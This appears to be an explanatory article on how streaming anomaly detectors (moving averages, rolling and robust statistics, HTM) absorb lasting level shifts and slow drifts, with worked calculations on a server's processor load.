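# How anomaly detectors come to accept a persistent change as normal

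## What does a detector mean by an anomaly?

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for patterns in data that depart from what is normal. Banks use it to find stolen cards, network operators to find intruders, and factories to find machines that are about to fail. Many detectors now monitor a stream, a series of measurements that keeps arriving, such as a temperature every five minutes or a count of logins every hour. They have to assess each measurement as it arrives, before later ones are available.

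The running example is a server that reports once a minute how busy its processor is. For months the load averages 40%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so most readings lie between 38% and 42%. Then the company running the server installs a new software release, and the load rises permanently to an average of 60%. The new release does more work, and nothing is broken. This change in load is called a level shift, which is a sudden and lasting change in the average of a measurement.

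A simple detector for this server starts from a baseline, a description of normal behaviour learned from past data. Here the baseline is just two numbers, 40 and 2. From it the detector computes an anomaly score, which measures how far an observation departs from the baseline. A common choice is the distance from the average in standard deviations:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|x - 40|}{2}$$

A reading of 43% scores 1.5, and a reading of 60% scores 10. The detector treats any reading whose score exceeds a threshold as an anomaly and raises an alarm. The documentation for *Anomaly Monitor*, a product of the computer monitoring company Datadog, gives a typical setting, which raises an alarm when a database server's processor load runs three standard deviations above its ordinary value over five minutes. On the example server, a threshold of 3 in both directions raises no alarm for readings between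 34% and 46%.

The threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed changes. If the readings follow a bell curve and do not depend on one another, about 0.27% of them will fall more than three standard deviations from the mean by chance. At one reading a minute, that is about four false alarms a day. A threshold of 4 cuts that to about one in eleven days, but the detector would then miss a real rise to 47%.

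### Where "normal" comes from

*Anomaly Detection*, a survey by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), gives the most general definition in wide use. It defines anomalies as patterns in data that do not fit "a well defined notion of normal behavior", but does not specify where that notion comes from. A load of 60% is an anomaly if "normal" means the months before the release, but ordinary if it means what the new release does on a machine of this size. Both readings satisfy the definition. Savage, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Anomaly Detection in Online Social Networks*, call such definitions imprecise because the size of deviation that matters depends on the problem. The survey makes the same point: a small fluctuation may be an anomaly in a patient's temperature but insignificant in a share price.

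*Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Lavin and Ahmad, 2015) introduced a collection of data streams, most of them real, on which people had marked the anomalies by hand. Lavin and Ahmad, who worked at Numenta, a company that developed its own detector, needed a definition that would work for any stream. They defined an anomaly as a pattern that does not conform to the stream's earlier patterns. They conclude that a new behaviour "can be anomalous at first but ceases to be anomalous if it persists". In one of their example streams, the measurement never returns to its old level after a burst of spikes, and they describe the new level as soon becoming the normal pattern.

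In the first minute after the release, a server load of 60% is unlike anything in the stream's past. Some weeks later, most recent readings are near 60%, so another one fits the pattern. The load is the same, but the past it is compared with has changed. Absorption is when a lasting change enters the baseline in this way and stops being flagged. How long the change must last before this happens depends on how the detector computes its baseline.

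Chandola and colleagues distinguish anomaly detection from novelty detection, the search for patterns nobody has seen before, such as a new topic in a discussion group. In their account, novel patterns differ from anomalies in that they are typically added to the normal model after detection. Under Lavin and Ahmad's definition, every anomaly that lasts is also added to the normal model, so whether to learn a pattern depends only on whether it persists.

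*Catching Every Ripple* (2026), which presents a detector for changing streams, still defines an anomaly relative to the stream's "current nominal distribution", and adds that this distribution evolves.

### Unusual values and unusual sequences

The score above uses one reading at a time, so it misses anomalies that show up only across a sequence of readings. Suppose the server's load freezes at exactly 40.0% for three hours. Every reading scores zero, the most normal score possible. But the load has always wobbled by a point or two, so the program reporting it has probably hung. Ahmad and Purdy (2016), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics*, call a value outside the usual range a spatial anomaly, and an unusual sequence of values within the range a temporal anomaly. To catch the frozen load, a detector needs a baseline that describes how readings usually follow one another.

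Chandola and colleagues give the example of a computer's activity log, in which a buffer overflow (a program writing past the end of its memory), a remote login and a file transfer are not anomalous individually. When they occur one directly after another, they are typical of an attack in which an outsider breaks in and copies data out. Whether a value is anomalous can also depend on context, such as the time of year. A temperature of 35°F is an anomaly in summer but not in winter, and a $1,000 shopping bill that is normal for a customer in Christmas week is unusual in July.

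Their most awkward example for a rule based on persistence is a heart trace that dips to a low value, as it does in every beat, but stays there for too long. The anomaly is the duration of the low value, which is normal in itself. The low value therefore has to persist before there is anything to detect, but a detector that keeps learning from the same trace would come to treat the prolonged low value as normal if the condition went on long enough.

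### An anomaly is not a fault

An anomaly doesn't have to be bad. Ahmad and Purdy give the examples of rising readings from an engine's temperature sensor, which may mean the engine is about to fail, and rising clicks on a new product's web page, which mean the product is popular. Both are unusual compared with past data, and both may call for action.

Engineers distinguish faults from symptoms. The International Federation of Automatic Control's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines a fault as an "unpermitted deviation" of a system property from its acceptable, usual or standard condition, and a symptom as a change in an observable quantity from normal behaviour. By these definitions, a detector finds symptoms. Load readings alone do not show whether a deviation is permitted, because that depends on what people want from the system.

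Anomalies and faults can occur separately. One of Lavin and Ahmad's streams records the temperature inside a large industrial machine, with three marked anomalies: a planned shutdown, a subtle change in behaviour, and a catastrophic failure. The shutdown was an anomaly without a fault. The subtle change was the start of the problem that later destroyed the system, and it is surely the one an operator would least want the detector to accept as normal. A fault can also exist without an anomaly. If a runaway process had been using a tenth of the server's capacity since monitoring began, the 40% baseline would already include it, and no reading would ever reveal it.

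Even a good detector therefore produces reasons to investigate more than findings. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, say that statistical analysis alone can seldom establish fraud. They give an example in which a method correctly classifies 99% of legitimate transactions and 99% of fraudulent ones, and one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent. Only about nine of every hundred transactions the method flags are frauds. The other ninety-one are legitimate, and someone has to check all hundred to tell which are which.

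### The past, the neighbours and the rulebook

A detector can compare a stream's behaviour with more than the stream's own past. Bolton and Hand note that expected values may come from the past of the system under study or from similar systems. The documentation for Datadog's *Outlier Monitor* describes a tool that compares similar systems, flagging a web server that handles an unusual number of requests compared with the others in its pool. Expectations can also come from written requirements. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, uses a definition of *anomaly* from an international engineering standard that covers conditions that deviate from expectations based on specifications, design documents or standards, but also includes expectations based on someone's experience.

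In this example, the server is one of a pool of ten, only that server gets the new release, and the company's capacity plan sets a limit of 50% load. All three comparisons flag the release on the first day, but they differ in what happens afterwards.

| Compared with | First day at 60% | Six months later, still at 60% | What ends the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own recent past | Alarm | No alarm | Time alone, as new readings replace old ones in the baseline |
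| The nine other servers | Alarm | Alarm | The others get the release too, or this one loses it |
| The written limit of 50% | Alarm | Alarm | The load falls, or someone changes the limit |

Persistence itself is a reason to stop flagging only in the top row, and only if the baseline is adaptive, meaning that the detector updates it with new data as it runs. A detector with a frozen baseline, which is set at a chosen time and stays the same until someone changes it, also compares new data with the past, but it would keep the server flagged for as long as the load stayed at 60%.

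Savage and colleagues make the same distinction for social networks. They call an anomaly dynamic if it stands out against the network's earlier behaviour and static if it stands out against the rest of the network. Their example is the email archive of Enron, the American energy company. One analysis looked for moments when a person suddenly sent more emails than before. Another did not use timing and found a star-shaped pattern around Ken Lay, a former chief executive, who wrote to large numbers of people who did not write to one another. Lay would have remained just as much of an outlier in the second analysis even if he had emailed this way for years.

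The alternatives to comparison with the past also have weaknesses. If all ten servers get the release on the same night, comparison within the pool raises no alarm, even in the first minute. *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis* (Weston, Hand and colleagues, 2017) compares each credit card account with accounts that have behaved similarly. It has to deal with a worse version of this problem, in which fraud has contaminated the peer group itself. A written limit catches only the problems its writer thought of. An upper limit of 50%, for example, misses a server that drops to 5% because no requests are reaching it. Comparison with the past needs only the stream, not similar systems or a specification, which probably explains much of its appeal for general-purpose tools.

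### Drift, and the case for continued learning

A change over time in what is normal for a system, whether sudden or gradual, is called drift, or concept drift in machine learning. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal definition. Drift has occurred between two times if the joint distribution $P(X, Y)$ differs between them, where $X$ is the measurements and $Y$ is their correct labels, normal or anomalous. This can happen because different measurements arrive, which changes $P(X)$, or because the same measurement now deserves a different label, which changes $P(Y \mid X)$.

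The software release changes $P(X)$: readings near 60% used to be almost absent and are now typical. Whether a reading of 60% should now be labelled "normal" depends on $P(Y \mid X)$, but the stream has no labels from which to estimate it. Parrino and colleagues follow the common practice of using a large change in $P(X)$ as a proxy for concept drift. A detector without labels probably has no alternative, but a stuck process that pushed the load to 60% would change $P(X)$ in the same way. Drift can also occur whether or not the system is healthy. Their list of drifts includes the seasons as well as the slow degradation of a sensor, which is a fault.

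A detector needs to go on learning because a frozen baseline becomes outdated when normal behavior changes. On the server with its baseline frozen at 40%, nearly all of the 1,440 daily readings set off the alarm after the release, and the staff will soon mute it. The frozen baseline can also hide a fault. If half the jobs on the server crash a month later and the load falls back to 40%, that reading gets a score of zero. Ahmad and Purdy show a similar real case, a rented Amazon server whose processor use changed when its software did, and they call continuous learning "essential" for such data. Lavin and Ahmad point out that most applications have many streams and little opportunity for anyone to intervene, so people can't reset each baseline by hand. The same problem develops more slowly in fraud detection, where honest customers gradually change their habits, and Bolton and Hand recommend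 updating the models to avoid spurious alarms.

The evidence that current updating methods provide the expected benefit is weak, although the argument for updating is a good one. Parrino and colleagues tested 19 detectors that learn once and then stay fixed against 10 that keep updating, on real data from 17 collections. The fixed detectors were 64% more accurate on average, and 47% more accurate when they had only half the training data. On the 75 series with the strongest drift, where updating should help, the gap was smaller but the fixed detectors were still more accurate. They seem to have done better partly because most of the updating methods are built to detect isolated odd values and miss odd sequences. On series that contained only isolated anomalies, the best four detectors of each kind did about equally well.

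A fixed model does not always have a frozen baseline, either. The best fixed detector was a neural network that forecasts the next reading from the last few and scores the error. If such a network has learned that each reading tends to resemble the ones just before it, it may accept a load of 60% as normal within minutes of the release, without further training.

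## Why does a lasting change stop being flagged, and how soon?

For simple detectors, arithmetic shows how long the alarms last. The server in the example ran at an average load of 40% with a standard deviation σ of 2 points, and the new release raised the average by δ = 20 points, or 10σ. The threshold L is 3. Every minute, the detector scores the new reading against a baseline built from earlier readings, then adds that reading to the baseline, whether or not it raised an alarm. This last step follows the update rule, which determines which new observations may change the baseline, and by how much. If the rule kept flagged readings out of the baseline, the server would stay flagged permanently.

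The calculations below use a typical reading after the release, exactly at the new average of 60%. Real readings vary around that average, so alarms gradually become less frequent instead of stopping all at once.

### An average that follows the readings

A common baseline is the exponentially weighted moving average. After each reading $x_t$, the baseline $b$ moves a fixed fraction λ of the way towards it:

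$$b_t = (1-\lambda)\,b_{t-1} + \lambda x_t$$

With λ = 0.01, the newest reading has a weight of 1%, and the weight of every older reading shrinks by 1% at each step. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* (2024), which extends the idea from averages to other fitted models, points out that a computer can do this by storing only the current average, not past readings. The method therefore needs little memory, even when it runs on thousands of streams.

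The first reading at 60% meets a baseline of 40%, a gap of 20 points. The baseline then moves up by 0.2 points, so the second reading meets a gap of 19.8. Each gap is 99% of the one before, and after $n$ new readings the gap is

$$\delta(1-\lambda)^n$$

Suppose the alarm band has a fixed width of Lσ, or 6 points on either side of the baseline. The alarms continue while the gap is larger than that:

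$$n < \frac{\ln(\delta/L\sigma)}{-\ln(1-\lambda)} = \frac{\ln(20/6)}{0.01005} \approx 119.8$$

The detector therefore flags 120 readings, which takes two hours. The gap is 6.05 points after 119 readings and 5.99 after 120. The baseline has only reached 54% by then, so the alarms stop well before it matches the new load.

The duration of the alarms grows with the logarithm of the shift's size, so a larger shift prolongs them only a little. If the load had jumped to 80%, twice as big a shift, the alarms would have lasted 189 minutes, only 69 minutes longer. Those 69 minutes are the half-life of the average, the time it takes to halve its gap from the new level. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* gives this half-life as $-\log 2/\log\beta$, where β is 1 − λ. A shift ten times as large, which is possible for a count of logins but not for a processor already at 40%, would add less than four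 hours.

Because the readings are noisy, the alarms stop gradually. After 91 minutes, the gap has shrunk to 4σ and the detector still flags 84% of readings. At two hours it flags half of them, and at 160 minutes, when the gap is 2σ, it flags 16%. To someone watching, the alarms would become intermittent over about an hour, much as they would if the problem were clearing up by itself.

Quality engineers use this design in factories. A control chart plots measurements from a production process against alarm limits. If the limits move with an exponential average, it is called a moving centerline chart. Mastrangelo and Brown studied how well such charts detect shifts and recommended changes to catch small shifts sooner. Louw, Malela-Majika and colleagues (2026), in *Windowed Mean Drift Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, tested a chart of this type on 100 artificial readings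 with a standard deviation of 1. The average jumped from 1 to 6 at the 51st reading and stayed there. The chart flagged four readings, all within a span of about ten, and accepted the other 46 at the new level. It stopped flagging so soon partly because it also re-estimated the spread from recent errors. Louw and colleagues counted the first alarm as correct and the other three as false positives.

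Louw and colleagues show that the exponential average is the best possible forecast for one kind of wandering process, in which a share λ of every surprise becomes permanent and the rest is temporary noise. If the server's load wandered in this way, it would be right to move the baseline with the readings. A software release is a different kind of event, but the formula treats it as a run of 120 surprises in the same direction and adds 1% of each to the baseline.

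The alarms fade because the average serves as the baseline and moves with the data. On the server with λ = 0.01, a 20-point rise stops being flagged in two hours. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012) describes the formula's original use, in which the average is tested against a known, fixed mean. Used that way on the same server, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.14 points, so a three-sigma limit is 0.43 points above 40%. A lasting rise of one point would carry the average over that limit and keep it there. A longer memory then helps to detect small shifts. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (2026) compared weights of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98 on the past, and 0.98 detected small and moderate lasting shifts soonest.

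### Forecasts that recover while the process does not

Successive measurements from a factory process often resemble one another, so many control charts track forecast errors, the differences between each measurement and a model's forecast of it. Dyer, Adams and Conerly (2002), in *A Simulation Study Of The Impact Of Forecast Recovery For Control Charts*, describe how the forecasts adjust to the new level after a lasting shift and the errors shrink. Statisticians call this forecast recovery, a slightly misleading name, since the process itself has not recovered.

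Dyer and colleagues tabulate the expected error step by step for several models. In one, each reading has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, so the forecast stays close to the last reading. A shift of size 1 produces an error of 1.00 at first and 0.05 from the next reading onwards. A shift of 10σ therefore produces one error of 10σ, followed by errors averaging 0.5σ, so the chart would raise one alarm. The errors shrink much faster than with the exponential average, even though nobody has retrained the model.

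When the correlation is only 0.475, however, the error falls to 0.53 and stays there. This model's forecast mixes the last reading with a fixed long-run average, which acts as a frozen baseline. A 10σ shift would leave a permanent error of about 5σ, and the alarms would not stop. Whether a forecasting detector accepts a lasting change therefore depends on how strongly its forecasts return to a fixed level. Detectors that learn sequences also come to forecast new behaviour, but less directly.

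Tang's (2011) master's thesis, *Monitoring Autocorrelated Processes*, includes a model that forecasts with the exponential average, using λ = 0.1. The error is practically zero after 50 readings, which agrees with the formula above, since 0.9^50 is about 0.005. Tang writes of a "limited window of opportunity" for catching the shift, and says that a chart that misses this window can't detect the shift later.

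This matters most for moderate shifts. In the model with a correlation of 0.95, the first reading after a 3σ shift has an even chance of crossing a three-sigma limit. If it doesn't, the remaining error is only 0.15σ, and the next alarm comes after about 330 readings on average, hardly sooner than it would by chance on an unchanged process. Half of such shifts are therefore missed at first, and any later alarm is mostly due to chance. An average detection time doesn't show this, because it combines immediate detections with these very late alarms. For this reason, Dyer and colleagues also report the proportion of simulated shifts that a chart has caught by each reading after the shift.

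### When the spread is recomputed as well

So far the alarm band on the server has had a fixed width. Many detectors instead recompute the standard deviation from the same recent readings as the mean, so the band widens when a stream becomes noisier. This makes the alarms much shorter.

Take a window of the last 100 readings, and let $p$ be the share of them that came after the release. The mean of the window is 40 + 20$p$, and its variance is

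$$\sigma^2 + \delta^2 p(1-p)$$

The first term is the ordinary noise. The second arises because the window now contains two groups of readings 20 points apart, and the standard deviation measures that distance as if it were scatter. A new reading at 60% scores

$$\text{score} = \frac{\delta(1-p)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\delta^2 p(1-p)}}$$

The first reading after the release scores 10. Once that reading is in the window, the standard deviation rises from 2 points to 2.8, and the next reading scores 7.0. With five new readings in the window the score is 4.0, and with nine it is just above 3. With ten, the mean is 42%, the standard deviation is 6.3 points, and the score is 2.8, so the alarms have stopped after ten minutes.

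The mean has moved only 2 of the 20 points by then, so the score has fallen almost entirely because the standard deviation has grown. With the same rolling mean and a fixed band of 6 points, the alarms would have lasted 70 minutes, because the mean would have had to climb to 54%. The same effect occurs with the exponential average. If the detector updates the variance with the same λ of 0.01 as the mean, the alarms last ten minutes instead of two hours.

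A more dramatic fault does not stay visible for longer. When δ is very large the noise term hardly matters, δ cancels, and the score tends to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

The score of a shifted reading equals the threshold $L$ when shifted readings make up a fraction $p = 1/(1+L^2)$ of the window. For a threshold of 3, that is one tenth of the window, or ten readings out of 100, however large the shift. Raising the threshold to 4 to reduce false alarms lowers the number to six.

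Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, came across this ceiling in records from more than 600,000 disk drives in backup systems. The drives worked in groups of 14, and each drive's score compared how busy it was with the rest of its group. No score was ever higher than 3.474. The team that supplied the data thought that some physical constraint was responsible. Chamness and Traylor proved that the cause was arithmetical: if $k$ of $n$ values are outliers, no score can exceed

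$$\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(n-k)}{nk}}$$

For one outlier among 14 drives, this gives a ceiling of 3.474. In a long window, the ceiling approaches the square root above. Scores reach the ceiling when all the outliers share one value and all the other readings share another, as in a clean level shift.

Two failing drives in the same group cannot score above 2.36, so a detector with a threshold of 3 would miss both. Shiffler had earlier proved that a single outlier among $n$ readings cannot score above $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$. A window of ten readings that includes the reading under test can therefore never produce a score of 3. A detector with that window and a threshold of 3 would run for years without raising an alarm, yet appear to work.

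On the server, the wide band also hides other problems. Fifty minutes after the release, half the readings in the window are from before it. The standard deviation is 10.2 and the detector accepts anything between about 19% and 81%, so a second fault that took the load to 80% would not be flagged. The band returns to its normal width only when the last reading from before the release leaves the window.

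### Medians last longer, up to a point

Statisticians call this effect masking: outliers distort the fitted baseline so much that they no longer stand out from it. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives a small example with five measurements of a length. Four are close to 6.3, and the fifth is 63.1 because of a misplaced decimal point. The wrong value scores 1.79, Shiffler's ceiling for five values, so a common cut-off of 2.5 misses it.

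Their remedy is to replace the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The MAD is the median of the values' distances from their median, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation on bell-shaped data. The value with the misplaced decimal point then scores 1,277.5.

The breakdown value of a statistic is the smallest share of the data that has to change to move the statistic arbitrarily far. In a large sample, this is practically zero for the mean and the standard deviation, and about 50% for the median and the MAD. Rousseeuw and Hubert note that no higher value is possible, because the clean data have to be in the majority.

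Hochenbaum, Vallis and Kejariwal (2017), in *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning*, adopted the median and MAD at Twitter for production data with relatively many anomalies. In their experience, anomalies typically made up less than 1% of application measurements and less than 5% of system measurements, such as processor load. The median and MAD can handle these anomalies easily because they tolerate up to 50% in the window. But a level shift adds another unusual reading every minute until such readings make up 100% of the window.

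With the median and MAD, the detector flags about 41 readings before the alarms stop, four times as many as with the mean and standard deviation. The new readings all lie above the old ones, so while they are a minority, the median of the window is still an old reading, though a higher one than before. With 40 new readings out of 100, the median is the 83rd percentile of the old readings, or 41.9%, and the MAD has grown from 2 points to about 5.8. A reading of 60% then scores 3.1 and still raises an alarm. After one more reading, the score falls to 2.9 and the alarms stop.

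Here a larger shift is flagged for only slightly longer. A jump to 80% sets off alarms for about 49 minutes, and no jump can set them off for much more than 50, because by then most of the readings are new. A third measure of spread, the interquartile range (the distance between the lower and upper quarter points of the data), breaks down once about 25% of the readings are new. Paired with the median, it gives about 26 minutes of alarms for either jump.

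The detector's baseline then shifts abruptly. When half the window is old readings and half is new, the median is near 50% and the MAD is about 15 points, so the detector accepts any load from roughly 6% to 94%. Ten minutes later, new readings are a clear majority, and a return to 40% raises an alarm. That alarm is useful if the load has dropped because half the jobs have crashed, which a baseline frozen at 40% would hide. But if the rise to 60% was the fault, the detector has stopped flagging it and will raise its next alarm when an engineer repairs it.

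### Changes too slow to flag

A level shift at least begins with a large gap, but a process that uses slightly more of the processor every minute might never produce one.

Suppose the load rises steadily by $r$ points per reading, and the baseline is the exponential average with a fixed band. At each step the rise adds $r$ to the gap, and the movement of the baseline removes a fraction λ of it. The two effects balance when the gap is

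$$\frac{r}{\lambda}$$

From then on, the baseline climbs at the same speed as the load and stays that far behind it. The gap never reaches the edge of the band if $r$ is below λLσ, which is 0.06 points a minute on the server. For example, a rise of 0.01 points a minute takes the load from 40% to 100% in a little over four days. The baseline stays one point behind throughout, and the only sign of the rise in the alarms is about nine chance crossings a day instead of four.

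With a rolling mean and standard deviation, even the speed of the rise stops mattering once the rise fills the window. The newest reading is $(W+1)/2$ steps above the mean of the $W$ readings before it, and the standard deviation of $W$ evenly spaced values is $\sqrt{(W^2-1)/12}$ steps. Each step is $r$ points, so $r$ cancels when one divides the first by the second:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{3}\,\sqrt{\frac{W+1}{W-1}}$$

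During a steady, noise-free rise, each new reading scores 1.75 against a window of 100 readings, and the score approaches √3, or 1.73, for longer windows. The rise alone therefore cannot reach a threshold of 3. Noise in the window increases the standard deviation, which lowers the score of a typical reading. Robust statistics do not help, because with the median and MAD the same rise scores only about 1.36.

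A steep enough rise does trigger alarms at first, while the window still contains flat readings. If the load climbs by 0.6 points a minute, a typical reading scores above 3 from the 14th minute to the 27th. The alarms then stop at a load of about 56%, and the load keeps climbing to 100% without triggering another. An operator who saw the alarms stop might reasonably conclude that the worst was over.

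Louw and colleagues say that one benefit of the moving baseline is that the chart stays within its limits while a process changes slowly and steadily. They also say that the moving limits make the chart more sensitive to gradual drifts. These claims are hard to reconcile, and for the slowest drifts the formula r/λ supports only the first. Staying within the limits is a benefit if customers are gradually sending the server more work, but not if a fault is gradually using up its capacity.

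The table gives the results for the server, with λ = 0.01 for the exponential averages and a window of 100 readings for the rest. The durations are for a typical reading and assume that the old readings follow a bell curve.

| Baseline and spread | Alarms after a jump to 50% (5σ) | After a jump to 60% (10σ) | After a jump to 80% (20σ) | During a steady rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential average, fixed band | 51 minutes | 120 minutes | 189 minutes | None below 0.06 points a minute |
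| Exponential average and standard deviation | 7 | 10 | 11 | Score settles at about 1.0 |
| Rolling mean, fixed band | 40 | 70 | 85 | None below 0.12 points a minute |
| Rolling mean and standard deviation | 7 | 10 | 10 | Score settles at about 1.75 |
| Rolling median and interquartile range | 21 | 26 | 26 | Score settles at about 1.36 |
| Rolling median and MAD | 25 | 41 | 49 | Score settles at about 1.36 |

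How long a detector flags a lasting change depends at least as much on how it measures spread as on how it measures the average. Suppose two detectors both compare the load with its recent mean and use a threshold of three standard deviations. One can still flag the same event at least seven times as long as the other, simply because one calculates the standard deviation from last month's data and the other from the last 100 minutes.

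### How long should the memory be?

Lengthening the memory, with a longer window or a smaller λ, increases all the durations roughly in proportion. For the exponential average with a fixed band, the 10σ release causes alarms for 12 minutes at λ = 0.1, two hours at 0.01, 20 hours at 0.001 and about eight days at 0.0001.

The formula does not depend on the cause of the shift, so the eight days of alarms are all false if the release is harmless, but give staff time to notice the problem if the shift is a fault. Suppose a fault begins on a Friday evening and the staff return 60 hours later. To keep the alarms going until Monday morning, λ has to be about 0.0003, and every harmless release that causes a shift of the same size will then also set off around 3,600 alarms. With two such releases a week, the server would be in alarm about 70% of the time. Even this setting misses a steady rise of less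 than about 3 points a day.

A short memory also makes a detector's estimates noisier, because they are based on fewer readings. *Expected Similarity Estimation for Large-Scale Batch and Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2016) describes the choice of forgetting rate as a compromise between fast adaptation and robustness against noise. Hochenbaum and colleagues likewise note that the error in the standard deviation grows as the window shrinks.

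The effect of window length on false alarms is easy to calculate if the readings are independent and follow a bell curve. Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, note that a new reading scored against an estimated mean and standard deviation follows a scaled version of Student's t distribution, which produces extreme values more often than the bell curve. On an unchanged server, a threshold of 3 gives about four false alarms a day with a known baseline, about five with a window of 100 readings, and 27 with a window of ten. The shortest window, which stops flagging a real change soonest, therefore also raises the most false alarms.

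A detector with a long memory handles daily cycles poorly. If the server's load swings smoothly between 30% at night and 50% in the afternoon, a window of several days has a standard deviation of about 7.3 points. A reading of 60% in the middle of the night, twice the usual load for that hour, then scores only 2.7. At Twitter, Hochenbaum and colleagues found that a three-sigma rule missed anomalies that were unusual only for their time of day. Splitting the series into two windows did not help, and moving averages smoothed most of these anomalies away. They eventually removed the daily pattern and scored what was left.

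Some detectors avoid choosing a baseline length by using all the data since they started. Lombard and Hawkins discuss one, the self-starting cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small deviations and re-estimates the mean and standard deviation with every observation. With a simple score on a growing baseline, alarms last in proportion to the detector's age. A 10σ shift sets off alarms for about a tenth as long as the server had already been running, which is ten days after 100 days of history and five weeks after a year. Two identical servers with the same fault would therefore stop raising alarms weeks apart if one had been installed much earlier. The self-starting chart has a different weakness, because its rules require a fresh set of starting observations after every alarm. If nobody has removed the cause by then, those observations come from the new level, and the chart immediately treats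 that level as normal.

*Expected Similarity Estimation for Large-Scale Batch and Streaming Anomaly Detection* calls a fixed window or a fixed forgetting rate "blind" adaptation because it ignores whether anything has changed. In informed adaptation, a separate test looks for drift, and the detector gives new readings more weight once the test finds some. This handles noise well by allowing a long memory in quiet periods and a short one after a change. But it also makes the detector accept a change faster just when a fault would first appear. If the test raises λ from 0.01 to 0.1 as soon as the server's load jumps, the two hours of alarms become about 12 minutes, whether the cause is the new release or a stuck process.

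## How does a detector that learns sequences accept a new pattern?

A detector that learns sequences can represent a load that rises every night at three and falls again at four, which a moving average can't do because it stores only a single level. Lavin and Ahmad were developing one such detector, Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM), at Numenta when they wrote that a new behaviour stops being anomalous if it persists. Numenta based HTM on a theory of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, and described it as an anomaly detector in papers from 2015 to 2017. Most newer detectors use other methods, but HTM's learning rules are simple enough to work through by hand.

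### From a reading to a raw score

HTM first converts each reading into a sparse code, a long row of zeros with a few ones. *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model* (Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins, 2015) describes a version in which the row has 2,048 positions, called columns, and 40 of them are active at any time. The code can combine a measurement with the time of day and the day of the week. Close values share many active columns, so the codes for loads of 40% and 41% overlap heavily, while the code for 60% overlaps little with either.

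Each column contains 32 cells, which keep track of context. Cui and colleagues give the example of two sequences, A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y. The letter C activates the same columns in both, but after learning it activates different cells within them, depending on whether the sequence began with A or X. Links from those cells to others then produce the right prediction, D or Y. If C arrives without context, all the cells in its columns become active and HTM predicts both endings.

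The raw anomaly score compares this prediction with the next input. In the notation of Ahmad and Purdy, $a(x_t)$ is the code of the current input and $\pi(x_{t-1})$ is the prediction from one step earlier:

$$s_t = 1 - \frac{\pi(x_{t-1}) \cdot a(x_t)}{|a(x_t)|}$$

The product in the numerator is the number of active columns that HTM had predicted, and the denominator is the total number of active columns. LIST Group's *Anomaly detection with HTM* explains that the score is therefore the fraction of active columns that HTM failed to predict. If HTM predicted 30 of the 40 active columns, the score is 1 − 30/40 = 0.25. If it predicted none, the score is 1.

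Wrong predictions don't raise the score in this formula, because the denominator counts only the columns that became active. HTM can predict several inputs at once, and whichever one arrives scores zero. HTM can therefore come to accept a new pattern without giving up an old one. An entirely new pattern would still score about 0.82 on average if ten unrelated patterns were predicted together.

### Learning at every step

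HTM stores what it learns in the links between cells. Each link has a strength between 0 and 1 and contributes to predictions only when that strength is above 0.5. When HTM fails to predict an input, it creates or strengthens links from the cells that were active just before. With Cui and colleagues' settings, a new link starts at 0.21 and gains 0.1 each time the same transition recurs.

Suppose the example server starts running a backup that raises the load from 40% to 60% at 3 a.m. every night, and that the nights are otherwise identical.

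| Night | Link strength before 3 a.m. | Raw score at 3 a.m. | Link strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No link | 1 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.61 |

A cell needs more than 15 active links before HTM predicts it, but HTM can add up to 32 at a time, so here the links all pass 0.5 together. From the fifth night on, the backup's anomaly score is zero. The result would be the same if the load came from an intruder copying files every night at 3 a.m.

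Real nights vary, so HTM learns more slowly and the score falls more gradually. When HTM strengthens a group of links, those that start from inactive cells lose 0.1, so a link that fits only half the time gets no stronger overall. Longer patterns also need more repetitions. Cui and colleagues found that the number rose in proportion to how far back in the sequence HTM had to look.

They also tested HTM on half-hourly counts of New York taxi passengers. From 1 April, they reduced the weekday morning counts by 20% and raised the late evening counts by 20%. HTM's forecast error jumped immediately and fell back in about two weeks. By then, each altered half-hour had occurred about ten times.

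The same thing happens on servers. *Unsupervised real-time anomaly detection for streaming data* (Ahmad, Lavin and colleagues, 2017) shows a database server whose processor use rises to 30% and stays there. HTM's prediction error rises too, then drops once HTM has learned the new behaviour. *The Science of Anomaly Detection*, Numenta's white paper about its product for monitoring computers, describes a server where new software caused a jump in processor use. The product raised one alarm at the jump and another when the load fell back a few days later, but stopped flagging the higher load in between.

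HTM forgets much more slowly than it learns. When a predicted input doesn't arrive, the links behind that prediction lose only 0.01 in strength, so a link at full strength needs 50 failed predictions to drop to 0.5. Links that start from a load of 40% don't weaken while the load stays at 60%, because nothing activates them. If the load returned to 40% after some months, these rules imply that scores would be high only briefly before the old links took effect again. A moving average would flag the return for as long as it had flagged the rise.

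### When the scores themselves become normal

Some streams are too noisy for HTM to predict well. Ahmad and Purdy give the example of a load balancer, which distributes web requests among servers, and whose response time occasionally jumps at random. Each jump produces a high raw score, so a threshold on that score would cause many false alarms. Numenta's detector therefore calculates a second number, the anomaly likelihood, which shows whether recent scores are high for that particular stream:

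$$L_t = 1 - Q\left(\frac{\tilde{\mu}_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right)$$

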